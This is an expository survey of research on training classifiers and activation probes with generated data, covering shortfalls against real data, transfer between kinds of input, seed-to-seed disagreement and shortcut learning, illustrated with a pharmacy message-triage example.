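The test measures the size of the shortfall but does not identify its cause. Some kinds of input may be missing, some labels may be wrong, or the generated examples may share a style or contain artefacts, which are small traces of how the generator made them. More varied prompts could supply missing inputs but would not fix wrong labels or remove artefacts. To find the cause, researchers need experiments that change one property of the data at a time.

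### Realistic images and useful images

In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) applied the test to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They replaced every training photograph with a generated image of the same category and trained a standard classifier, ResNet-50, on the generated images. The classifier's accuracy on real photographs is the classification accuracy score. They note that other researchers had already proposed the idea independently at least four times, mostly for smaller generators.

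The score ranked two image generators in the opposite order to the Fréchet Inception distance, the usual measure of realism, which compares embeddings of real and generated images and is lower when they are more alike. BigGAN-deep had a distance of 11.8 and VQ-VAE-2 had 38.1, but classifiers trained on BigGAN-deep's images reached only 42.7% accuracy, compared with 54.8% for VQ-VAE-2's images and 73.1% for real photographs. Accuracy by category also showed that BigGAN-deep had failed to learn several categories, which nobody had reported before.

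A generator can score highly without covering the real distribution. A classifier only has to rank the correct category first, so it can succeed after learning from a distorted sample of that category. A generator that had memorised the training photographs would score as well as the photographs do.

### Newer generators, worse training data

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) found in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* that newer image generators make worse training data than older ones, although their images are more realistic and follow prompts more closely. They had thirteen open text-to-image models, released between 2022 and 2025, each generate 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet categories, with only the category's name as the prompt. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each model's 100,000 images. The table gives results for six of the generators.

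| Training images | Year of release | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | | 73.0% | |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| FLUX-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

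The decline is not perfectly steady, since Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than the older XL. Some of the lowest scores come from "turbo" models, which generate an image in four steps instead of 50. Stable Diffusion XL scored 30.5%, while its turbo version scored 10.3%. But none of the twelve later generators matched the oldest one. Models trained on the generated images to detect or outline objects showed a similar decline on real photographs. On a standard detection score, models trained on real photographs got 20.2, compared with 11.9 for those trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images and 3.1 for those trained on Qwen-Image images.

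A developer who chose a generator by its synthetic test score would have picked the turbo version of Stable Diffusion XL (99.2%) or Qwen-Image, the two worst on real photographs. As described earlier, synthetic scores helped to choose between 90 architectures trained on one generator's images, but they are a poor way to choose between generators. When a generator's images are more alike, they are easier to classify, so the synthetic score rises even as the images become less useful for training.

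### Separating artefacts from missing variety

Wrong labels probably explain little of this shortfall, because classifiers trained on real photographs recognised the generated images fairly well.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured one source of artefacts by passing real photographs through the component that many generators use to compress and reconstruct images. The reconstructions lose fine detail but still show the same subjects in the same settings, so the set covers the same kinds of image. Classifiers trained on them were 70.5% accurate on untouched photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.5's component and 70.6% with FLUX's, compared with 73.0% for classifiers trained on the originals. Compression therefore lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points, while the whole shortfall from training on generated images is 27.5 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 53.7 for FLUX-dev. When the classifier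 could use only fine detail, such as the texture of fur, Stable Diffusion 1.5's component lowered accuracy much more, from 51.6% to 37.6%.

Texture can go wrong in ways other than compression, so the researchers also tested texture and shape separately. They converted images to depth maps, which record how far each point is from the camera and so keep shape but remove colour and texture. They gave another classifier only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which contain texture but almost no shape. The gap between real and synthetic training data was much smaller for depth maps than for patches. It was also smaller when they kept only the coarse patterns in each image than when they kept only the fine ones. Generated textures therefore account for a substantial part of the gap, but some of it remained without them.

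The density and coverage scores described earlier also suggest that the generated images lack variety. Classifiers were generally more accurate when the generator's coverage was higher and its density lower. Many of the worst generators had high density and low coverage, so their images were concentrated in small parts of the real distribution. Others, including Stable Diffusion XL, scored low on both, which suggests that many of their images were unlike real photographs. In the published samples, newer generators tend to place the object in the centre against a plain or blurred background, so a classifier trained on such images sees few partly hidden objects in cluttered scenes, such as a teapot on a crowded shelf.

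### What detailed captions gain and cost

In a second set of experiments, GPT-4.1-nano wrote the prompts, which were two- or three-sentence descriptions of real training photographs. Coverage and accuracy on real photographs both rose, especially for generators that had done badly with category names alone. Classifiers that relied on shape improved, but those that relied on texture barely did. The remaining gap seemed to come mainly from incomplete coverage.

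Newer generators apparently follow a prompt so closely that they add little variety of their own. To check this, the researchers generated five images from each of only 100 different captions per category. Having fewer captions worsened results most for the newer generators that had improved most with captions.

The effect of captions on density is less clear, because the paper's results section reports that density fell, but its introduction and discussion describe a rise. The method also has a practical drawback. Each caption came from a real photograph, and a developer who already has 100,000 labelled photographs can train on those. The researchers call this setup a best case, and captions that a developer invents would probably help less.

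### Medical scans

Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, reviewed 160 studies of generated medical images published between January 2020 and September 2025. Models trained only on generated images usually did worse than models trained on real ones. Classification accuracy fell, but the largest reported loss was in segmentation, where a model outlines an organ or tumour. The Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, fell by a median of 10.2% in relative terms, so a score of 0.80 would fall to about 0.72.

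Adding generated images to real ones raised median accuracy by 4.3% and recall, the share of positive cases that a model finds, by 5.3%, but raised the Dice coefficient by only 1.2%. The reviewers suggest that segmentation benefits less because every boundary in a generated image must match its label exactly. If so, wrong labels cause part of the loss in segmentation, and covering more kinds of tumour would not fix that part. None of the reviewed comparisons separates the effect of wrong labels from the effect of poor coverage.

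These medians are rough. The reviewers gave every result equal weight because over 80% of the studies did not fully report sample sizes and a measure of variation. One study could also contribute several results. The reviewers judged only 60 of the 160 studies to have a low risk of bias. One concern was whether researchers had kept the generator's training images separate from the test images. If not, the generator might reproduce features of the test patients, making the generated data look more useful than it is. Three-quarters of the studies used generative adversarial networks and only 28 used the newer diffusion models, so the medians may not apply to current generators.

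The review left out microscope images, and a study of those had a better result. *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples* replaced real training images with generated ones in steps of 10% until no real images remained. Accuracy on real patients stayed stable throughout for three classification tasks, such as telling leukaemia patients from healthy donors. A classifier that chooses between two labels, as in the leukaemia task, may need less of the original variety than a model that outlines tumours.

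### Recognising rare diseases in children

Developers have the strongest reason to use generated data when real data is very scarce. Feng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?*, trained models to recognise 103 rare genetic conditions from photographs of children's faces. Their generated set contained 100 faces per condition, ranked by similarity to real faces with that condition. They trained six models on the top-ranked images, in sets of 2,000 to 10,000, and tested them on real faces. The table shows how often the first guess was correct.

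| Model | Real faces only | 8,000 generated faces | 10,000 generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 3.1% | 8.0% | 5.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.9% | 7.1% | 3.5% |
| FaceNet | 9.9% | 13.3% | 9.7% |
| VGG16 | 11.7% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| Swin-T | 14.3% | 12.4% | 5.3% |
| DenseNet-169 | 15.9% | 11.5% | 4.4% |

With 8,000 generated faces, three of the six models matched or beat the same models trained on real faces. Those three were the least accurate of the six with real data, and no model trained on generated faces reached the 15.9% accuracy of DenseNet-169 trained on real ones. A random guess would be right about 1% of the time, so all of these models learned something, but none is close to accurate enough to diagnose a child on its own.

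The result depends heavily on which generated images are used. Increasing the set from 8,000 to 10,000 images added those least similar to real faces and cut DenseNet-169's accuracy by more than half. Feng and colleagues think the added images were redundant or of lower quality. They also needed real faces to make the synthetic set, both to tune the generator for each condition and to rank its output. The paper supports using a few real images to produce many generated ones, but a developer with no real images could not repeat the method.

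### Why subjective text tasks suffer more

For text, the shortfall varies greatly between tasks. In *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) compared ten tasks using GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than today's generators. For each label, the model generated 3,000 texts, either from a description alone or with a few real examples in each prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned BERT, a small pretrained language model, on either real texts or the same number of generated ones. They also had online workers label a sample of the real texts and measured agreement on a scale from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (perfect).

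| Task | Agreement between people | Accuracy with real training data | Generated from a description | Generated with real examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 0.51 | 95.3% | 89.3% | 91.6% |
| Spam text messages | 0.27 | 98.8% | 95.1% | 94.8% |
| Humour | 0.06 | 97.0% | 61.7% | 87.0% |
| Irony in tweets | 0.03 | 73.9% | 63.6% | 81.9% |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 0.01 | 90.3% | 51.2% | 64.8% |

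Li and colleagues offer two explanations for the larger losses on subjective tasks. The gap in variety between generated and real texts was wider on these tasks, so the generated texts may have lacked whole styles of joke or sarcasm. The "correct" label may also be a majority opinion that the generator cannot easily reproduce.

Some of the shortfall on humour and sarcasm may also come from how the datasets were compiled. People hardly agreed about humour or sarcasm, yet BERT trained on real texts matched the datasets' labels 97% and 90% of the time. It must have learned something that correlates with the labels other than what these readers found funny or sarcastic. For example, the sarcasm headlines came from a few selected sources, so BERT may have learned each source's style. A generator working from a description has no information about such patterns, but a few real examples can reveal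 them. This part of the shortfall would matter less to a developer whose real inputs come from elsewhere.

Irony in tweets was an exception, because models trained on texts generated with real examples did better than models trained on the real data. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because language models are good at this sort of creative writing, but they did not test that explanation.

### Small models that beat their generator

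Pecher and colleagues asked whether it is better to use a large model to classify texts or to write training data for a smaller classifier. They had Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters generate 200 texts per label in 11 languages, including English, Welsh and Telugu. The tasks were to classify sentiment, topic and the intent of a request, plus sarcasm in English. Smaller models trained on as few as 50 of these texts classified better on average than Llama 3. When trained on all the texts, their average advantage was about 10 percentage points, excluding sarcasm. Fine-tuning a small model gained about 13 points in the languages with the least available text, but only 5 or 6 in English and German.

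The advantage also depended on the task. In intent recognition, small models gained up to 40 points in languages with little available text. In sentiment classification, a fine-tuned small model never beat the generator. Sentiment classification is a common task and had only two labels here, so the generator could already do it well.

Llama 3's prompts for writing training data included ten human-written texts, but it classified without any examples. The small models therefore benefited indirectly from real examples, and their better results than Llama 3's do not mean that the generated texts cover the real ones.

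A comparison with human-written training data is a better test of coverage. Up to about 100 examples, generated and human-written texts were about equally useful for fine-tuning. After that, results kept improving with human texts but levelled off with generated ones. With 400 examples, the gap reached 10 points in the languages with less available text and 5 points in English and German. The researchers attribute this to lower variety in the generated texts, though they used no method to increase it. We would expect this pattern if coverage were incomplete, because the first examples teach the most common kinds of input, which both sets contain, and later human examples add kinds that the generator rarely or never writes.

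### Larger gaps with matched sets of text

*Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* found larger gaps. The researchers compared human and generated training sets of equal size on four tasks, using four generators with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They also tested some models on text from a different source than the human training data. For sentiment, for example, the human training data was film reviews and the outside test used Yelp reviews. The table gives the best result for any generator. Scores are not comparable across tasks because each task uses its own measure.

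| Task | Human data, usual test | Generated data, usual test | Human data, outside test | Generated data, outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment on a five-step scale | 58.1 | 43.0 | 57.1 | 44.1 |
| Emotions in tweets | 59.0 | 40.8 | | |
| Parts of speech | 93.0 | 82.2 | 94.4 | 86.7 |
| Grammatical links between words | 93.2 | 24.9 | 92.3 | 27.9 |

In synthetic-to-real comparisons, the human training and test data usually come from the same collection, so a model trained on the human data may score higher because of quirks that the two share. Here the gaps were only 2 to 4 points smaller on the outside tests, so shared quirks explain a small part of them.

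The very low scores for grammatical links are mostly a labelling problem. The generators had to label each word with the word it depends on, and the researchers had to repair about 28% of these links to give the sentences a valid structure. A link can also be valid but wrong, so the true error rate may be higher. The generators could write ordinary English sentences but could not analyse them reliably, and more varied sentences would not have helped.

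For *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025), Zhu, Lin and colleagues generated sets of questions and answers and sets of short stories at seven levels of diversity, and fine-tuned three language models on each set. Greater diversity gave better results on real test data, but real training data of the same size was always better. The researchers made the stories more diverse by giving the generator more topics, which also moved them further from the real stories. The KL divergence between the generated and real stories rose from 2.45 to 3.02.

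### A small share of human data

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, kept the size of the training set fixed and gradually replaced human examples with generated ones. They used eight fact-checking and question-answering datasets, in which every example is based on a real passage of text. Replacing up to 90% of the human examples usually lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered it much more. In sets of 5,000 examples, 125 human-written ones were enough to reliably improve performance over generated data alone. On one dataset, adding 200 human examples helped as much as adding about 17,000 generated ones.

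The generated questions were longer than human ones and copied more of their wording from the passage. They also covered more parts of the passage, while people asked mostly about the beginning. The generated set was therefore more diverse in that respect, but its questions were not spread across the passage in the same proportions as human ones. A few human examples could correct several of these differences at once. We can't tell which difference mattered most, because Ashok and May found no general pattern in the errors of models trained on each type of data.

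Every condition used real passages, so the generator never had to invent topics. A pharmacy developer who starts from a one-line description relies on the generator for both the situations and the wording, and could lose more.

### Why results differ so much

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how much real data the generator had used. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023), researchers fine-tuned the generator Imagen on ImageNet before using it to produce training images. A ResNet-50 trained only on those images reached 69.2% accuracy on real photographs, against the 73.1% that Ravuri and Vinyals reported for real training data. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used untuned generators and category names, and their best result was 27.5 points below training on real data. The two experiments differ in the number of categories and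 other details, but a generator tuned on the same collection as the test photographs clearly has an advantage. A narrow model described as "synthetic-only" may therefore still depend on real data through its generator.

The real training set used for comparison can also be poor. *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images* reports a model trained on 181 real bone scans from one hospital to detect signs of cancer that had spread to the bones. Its AUROC on four groups of patients from elsewhere was between 0.49 and 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A model trained on generated data could match those scores and still perform poorly, so a developer should check its absolute score as well as how it compares with the model trained on real data.

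Finally, a real test set shows a gap in the synthetic data only if it contains enough of the missing kind of input. If the pharmacy's developer tested the classifier on 500 real messages, about 10 would be from carers. Three mistakes among those 10 would add only 0.6 points to the overall error rate, so the developer should calculate the error rate for each kind of message separately. Even then, three mistakes out of 10 are compatible with a true error rate from about 7% to 65%. Estimating a rate of 30% to within 10 points takes about 80 messages from carers, or roughly 4,000 real messages in all.

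## When training on one kind of input carries over to another

Leaving a kind of input out of the training data does harm only if what the model learned from other kinds fails to carry over to it. The pharmacy's classifier never trained on a carer's message such as "Mum started the new patches at noon and I can't wake her properly." But if it learned from customers' own messages that extreme drowsiness is an emergency, it may still send this one to a pharmacist. The 30% error rate on unseen kinds in the earlier calculation was a guess. The true rate depends on transfer, which is how well a model trained on one kind of input performs on another.

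At one extreme, training on any one kind of input works for all the others. The developer could generate only full-sentence questions, and the classifier would sort fragments and carers' messages just as well. Coverage would be low, but the gaps wouldn't reduce accuracy. At the other extreme, no kind helps with any other, and the developer has to generate enough examples of each. The bound described earlier, for classifiers whose output changes slowly with the input, applies only to inputs close to a training example. Training on one kind can also help with kinds that look very different, but a developer has to measure whether it does.

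### Three concepts and fourteen evaluation sets

Checkervarty measured transfer for activation probes that detect three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. The main experiments used activations from Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Four generators wrote the training conversations.

The concepts had four, four and six evaluation sets respectively, and each set counts as one kind of conversation. The high-stakes kinds are chatbot conversations, medical reports, dialogues between doctors and patients, and requests to an AI agent with tools. Each instruction kind contains one type of failure, in which the assistant refuses a harmless question, answers from a stereotype, contradicts a supplied source, exaggerates what a text says, or repeats an earlier answer after the user has moved on. The repeated-answer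 failure has two kinds, one with supplied documents and one in ordinary chat.

The generators received a prompt describing all the kinds of a concept, and Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of the resulting conversations. Using 80 conversations instead of 590 lowered the average AUROC by at most 0.024 for high-stakes probes and 0.055 for harmful-reply probes. For instruction probes, the drop was 0.076 to 0.208, depending on the generator.

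To compare these needs on one scale, Checkervarty fitted a curve to each probe's results and calculated its half-gain size, the number of training conversations that gives half the total improvement. For example, if a probe's AUROC starts at 0.6 and levels off at 0.9, the half-gain size is the number at which it reaches 0.75. The median was 22 conversations for high-stakes and harmful-reply probes and 164 for instruction probes. The concept and the evaluation set together explained 42% to 45% of the variation in the logarithm of half-gain size. The generator, the amount of detail in the prompt and the model whose activations the probe read explained less than 10%.

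### Whether each kind needs its own examples

Instruction probes might need more data simply because their training set mixes six kinds of conversation instead of four. To check this, Checkervarty sorted the generated conversations by kind and built three training sets for each evaluation set: one with only conversations of the same kind as the evaluation set, one with the whole mixture, and one with the mixture without that kind.

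Two statistics, R and G, compare the results. R is the half-gain size of the mixture divided by that of the target's own kind, so it is the number of mixed conversations needed to match one conversation of the target's kind. R is 1 if the kinds substitute freely for one another, and it equals the number of kinds if they don't substitute at all and have equal shares of the mixture. G is the share of the mixture's improvement that remains when the mixture leaves out the target's own kind. A third statistic, T, is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the concept's other kinds.

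The table gives medians for generated conversations and, in brackets, medians for conversations from the same sources as the evaluation sets. Checkervarty calls the second group real samples, although some contain template refusals or replies that a language model rewrote.

| Measure | High-stakes situations | Harmful replies | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, own kind only | 7 (12) | 7 (9) | 11 (17) |
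| Half-gain size, whole mixture | 8 (16) | 18 (20) | 117 (75) |
| R | 1.2 (1.5) | 2.1 (2.5) | 5.3 (4.7) |
| G | 95% (95%) | 90% (76%) | 67% (51%) |
| T | 0.98 (0.87) | 0.86 (0.75) | 0.80 (0.59) |

R is the median of many separate ratios, so it differs from the ratio of the two medians above it.

A single kind of input is about equally easy to learn for every concept, with 7 to 11 generated conversations of that kind giving half the improvement. Concepts differ in how much training on other kinds helps. Leaving the target's own kind out of training barely reduces a high-stakes probe's improvement but reduces an instruction probe's by a third. Instruction probes needed about ten times as many mixed conversations as the other probes, but only about 1.6 times as many of the target's own kind. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the difference in data needs to poor transfer, or 66% when using the real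 samples.

Individual results vary widely around these medians. For the kind in which the assistant repeats an earlier answer in ordinary chat, R was 32. But probes learned more about one kind of harmful reply from the other kinds than from generated conversations of that kind. When trained on real samples, probes did need examples of that kind, so the generated ones were probably poor.

Including the right kind of input in training didn't guarantee a good probe either. Probes trained on real samples of the target's own kind reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00, but for instruction following, those trained on generated samples levelled off at a median of 0.84, even with more of the same conversations. A developer can therefore list a kind of input and still cover it only partly, if the generator writes only some of the forms it takes.

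### Why instruction following resists transfer

When Checkervarty trained a probe on real samples of refusals, it did little better than chance on the other five kinds of instruction-following failure, probably because the failures have little in common. A probe can recognise a refusal from the reply alone, but it needs information about both questions to recognise a repeated answer. A probe trained on the other five kinds transferred much better, keeping 85% of the improvement on refusals.

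A request to issue a tornado warning and a consultation about advanced cancer differ in format, but both describe situations where the stakes are high. A large language model plausibly represents those stakes similarly in both, though the study did not test this directly.

Some of the difference could also come from how the evaluation sets were built. Each instruction set pairs a good and a bad reply to the same message, so a probe can't use the topic to tell them apart. The high-stakes sets aren't paired, so a probe may do well on them partly by recognising dangerous topics. Pairing can't explain the whole difference, because three of the four harmful-reply sets are also paired, and harmful-reply probes still transferred better than instruction probes.

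Comparing activations without training a probe was a poor substitute for measuring transfer. For each kind of input, the average difference between the activations of the two classes gives a direction. The directions for different kinds of input were about equally unrelated for all three concepts, even though transfer was nearly complete for one concept and poor for another.

### A check that needs no real traffic

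A developer can measure T before deployment by generating examples of each kind of input the model should handle, training on one kind and testing on the others. In the pharmacy, this would mean training on full-sentence questions and testing on generated fragments. A low score would show that the classifier needs plenty of fragments in its training data.

Checkervarty also gives a formula that turns T into an estimate of R for a concept with K kinds:

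R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

The estimate of R is 1 when T is 1 and K when T is at chance (0.5). With four kinds and a T of 0.7, R would be about 2.8, so if one kind alone needs 10 examples for half the improvement, the mixture would need about 28. The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value on 12 of the 14 evaluation sets with real samples, and on 8 of 13 with generated ones. The estimate can rank concepts by how much data they need, but T did not reliably rank the kinds within a concept.

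Tests on generated samples also overstate transfer between kinds of input. T was higher on generated than on real samples for all three concepts. For refusals, it was 0.90 on generated conversations and 0.56 on real ones. This may be because conversations from one generator share phrasing that separates the two classes, which a probe can use on every generated kind but not on real inputs. Checkervarty also used held-out conversations from the evaluation sources to decide when to stop training, so the published values of T for generated data depend on those conversations. A developer without them would have to use generated conversations for this decision too.

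The check's most important limit is that it covers only the kinds of input someone thought to list. The pharmacy's developer never thought of carers, so no test of transfer between the listed kinds would include them. Good transfer among the listed kinds is some reason to expect good transfer to the others, but the kinds that come to mind first may be the most alike.

McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe to detect high-stakes messages using generated messages in one language, then tested it on the others. They did the same with length, tone and style, and none of these differences significantly affected accuracy. Yet on social media posts about mental health, their probes did worse than nearly all the language models in the comparison, and the researchers do not know why. Checkervarty reused four of their six evaluation sets but not this one, so the finding that different kinds of high-stakes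 input are almost interchangeable comes from a selection that leaves out the hardest known case.

### Breadth against depth

A developer with a fixed budget can generate either more kinds of input (breadth) or more examples of each kind (depth). Earlier work on probes supports breadth. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained probes to tell whether an answer is factually correct. A probe trained on one dataset was 82% accurate on that dataset but averaged 54% on eight others, where guessing would give 50%. Training on 41 datasets raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70%. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, which fits Checkervarty's finding that a probe learns a single kind of input from very few examples. *Only-IF* (2024) similarly reports that language models trained to follow instructions handled instructions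 with unfamiliar meanings only if the training instructions were diverse enough.

Broader training data helps more when training on one kind of input carries over poorly to others. When Checkervarty added descriptions of the evaluation kinds to the generators' prompts, AUROC at 590 conversations rose by 0.14 to 0.18 on instruction following for three of the four generators. The increase was 0.03 to 0.11 for high-stakes probes and at most 0.03 for harmful-reply probes.

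Depth also depends on each kind's share of the mixture. Checkervarty's prompts requested each kind in turn, but only 5% of the pharmacy's generated messages are fragments. If training on other kinds didn't help with fragments, the developer would need to generate about 200 messages to get ten fragments. Requesting fragments separately would take far fewer messages.

Adding more synthetic examples of the same kind can hurt performance when they repeat the generator's style. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam detectors on 1 to 10 real spam emails and had GPT-4o-mini write more like them. Adding a modest number of these helped about as much as doubling the number of real spam emails. Performance fell when they expanded the set 10 or 20 times, especially when they started with very few real emails. Some of the generated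 emails were nearly identical.

A small amount of real data from the target source can help more than generating more synthetic data. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes by adding 32 labelled examples from the evaluation sources. The synthetic data was still useful, because probes trained on both did better than probes trained on the real examples alone, even with 256 of them.

### When changing the probe replaces missing data

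A model sometimes fails on a kind of input missing from its training data because of how it combines information, and a different design can fix this without new data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training set had about 3,200 inputs, none of them very long. Experts had selected many of the attack requests, so this was not a test of synthetic data alone. The researchers then hid harmful requests in huge collections of computer code.

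| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaging over the whole input | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention, trained on short inputs | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Attention within short windows, trained on short inputs | 8.6% | 3.0% |

The linear probe averages its score over the entire input, so a short harmful request surrounded by ordinary code hardly affects it. An attention probe learns which parts to weight more heavily, but it can still miss the request. Adding long inputs to the training data solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. The last probe in the table scores a short window at a time and keeps the highest score. It worked nearly as well on long attacks without training on any long inputs.

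Even with the new design, the same probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, for which there were only 41 training examples. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and diverse training data. Before paying for more examples, a developer who finds poor transfer should therefore check whether the model can use what it has already learned.

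### Models without a large model's representations

A narrow model trained from scratch probably transfers less well than an activation probe, because it cannot draw on what a large model has already learned. McKenzie and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained a word-frequency classifier on the same synthetic messages as their probes, and it did far worse than the probes on the evaluation sets. A similar word-based classifier had reached 88.9% accuracy on the synthetic training data, so counting words was enough to learn the task as it appeared in that data, but not enough to transfer well.

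The size of the underlying model matters too. With Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model Checkervarty tested, high-stakes probes still learned quickly, but instruction probes gained only 0.06 in AUROC between 10 and 590 conversations. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that probes on larger models generally needed fewer spam examples, though the trend was not perfectly steady.

Fine-tuned models also build on earlier training, but fine-tuning can make them fit a narrow training set too closely. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a fully fine-tuned language model transferred worse than the probes when both trained on a single task. With 14 training tasks, the fine-tuned model transferred better, with 78% accuracy on unfamiliar tasks compared with about 70% for the probes. A broad range of training tasks may therefore matter even more for a fine-tuned model than for a probe.

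For models that write text, training may also carry over unwanted behaviour to other inputs. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that language models trained only on material such as poetry or computer code still respond with a recipe when asked for one. It advises developers not to assume that a model adapted to one task will keep to that task on inputs unlike its training data.

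None of these studies measured R, G or T for a network trained from scratch, so the figure of 7 to 11 examples per kind should not be used to decide how many examples such a network needs. The LSTM described earlier had 200,000 generated examples and still scored barely above chance on one task. But the procedure for measuring transfer works with any classifier. The pharmacy's developer should run it on the model that will actually sort the messages, because a small model may transfer poorly even when a probe on a large model does well.

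## How models behave on inputs unlike their training data

Testing how well a model transfers between the kinds of input on a developer's list can't show how it will handle a kind missing from the list. Researchers often call a model's behaviour on such inputs unpredictable, which can mean that the developer can't know the error rate in advance, that equally good training runs produce models that give different answers, or that a model's wrong answers come with no sign of uncertainty.

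Each can be true without the others. If ten copies of the pharmacy's classifier all got the same 30% of carers' messages wrong, they would agree perfectly, but the developer wouldn't know about the 30% before the service opened. If the copies disagreed but each gave carers' messages low confidence scores, the pharmacy could pass every low-scoring message to a pharmacist.

### Equally good models that disagree

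*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) provides the best-known evidence that models trained the same way can disagree on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the starting parameters. On ordinary test photographs, the 50 copies had nearly identical accuracy, averaging 75.9% with a spread of 0.11 points. On pixelated photographs, the average was 19.7% and the spread was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as wide. Identically trained classifiers of retinal photographs also diverged on images from a type of camera absent from training.

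The paper calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. One model might recognise a dog mainly by its outline and another mainly by its fur. Both work on sharp photographs, and the training data doesn't favour either.

However, the 2.4-point spread across seeds is small compared with the average loss of 56 points from the change of input. A developer who had tested one copy on pixelated photographs could have predicted the results of the other 49 fairly well.

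Fine-tuned language models that differ only in their random seed can disagree even on familiar kinds of input. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that, on the most variable of several standard language tasks, accuracy across five seeds had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Three runs with different seeds varied by 7.7 points in accuracy, more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in the study. All three models still reasoned entirely in Greek and at about the same length, so a seed can change how often a model is right without changing how its answers look. Disagreement on new inputs is therefore evidence of underspecification only if it is clearly larger than disagreement on familiar ones.

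Models also seem to disagree most where they have the least training data. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared language models pretrained from different seeds. Their predictions became similar faster and more reliably for frequent words than for rare ones. Larger models grew more alike again late in training, but smaller ones never did. This gives developers of small narrow models some reason to expect more disagreement on rare kinds of input, although rare words are not the same thing.

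The pharmacy's developer could train ten copies of the classifier and look for real messages on which they disagree, without having to label those messages. Disagreement shows that the training data doesn't determine how to sort a message. Agreement is less informative because the copies can all learn the same wrong rule.

### Shortcuts in generated data

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about. Suppose the pharmacy's generator put the phrase "I'm worried" in nearly every urgent message and almost no routine ones. A classifier could learn to look for that phrase, and would then put the urgent message "took 2 by mistake dizzy" in the routine queue. It would still score well on held-out generated messages, because the phrase follows the same pattern in them.

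Researchers have found shortcuts like this in generated data for natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The second sentence alone shouldn't reveal the answer. But in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), classifiers that saw only generated second sentences did much better than they would have by always choosing the most common label. Single words revealed the label. For example, a second sentence containing a capitalised "There" usually followed from the first. These classifiers did much worse on sentences written by people than on sentences from other language models.

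Some of these words came from the developers' prompt. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that the prompt contained many of the give-away words for all three generators. In Mistral's output, "sitting" and "couch" were signs of a contradiction. If several generators copy from the same prompt, a classifier can use the same shortcut on all their outputs, so testing it on a second generator's examples may not expose the problem. Human writers also leave such clues. Both people and models, for example, tend to use negation when they write a contradiction. But a classifier needed far fewer words to sort the generated sentences than the human-written ones.

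A generator can also strengthen a shortcut that already exists in human data. Models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another often assume that it does if it repeats the same words. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) compares a human-made dataset with a synthetic version generated by a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Repeated words were more common in the synthetic version and more closely linked to the "follows" label. The researchers warn that this is a single case with a small generator, and that they can't separate the effect of the stronger shortcut from that of the synthetic data's lower variety.

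Generated examples may also be too easy. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026), researchers picked about 50 of the best images from each of several generators and tested classifiers trained on real images on them. The classifiers detected a larger share of the positive cases among the generated images than among matching real ones. A simpler boundary was also enough to separate the generated classes in an embedding. A model can do well on such images in training without learning the finer distinctions that real images require.

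When two features always occur together in training, a classifier can't learn from the data which one matters. According to *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a post on the forum LessWrong, classifiers usually rely on the "stronger" feature, and a feature's strength depends on the type of classifier. An activation probe and a fine-tuned model could therefore learn different shortcuts from the same generated messages.

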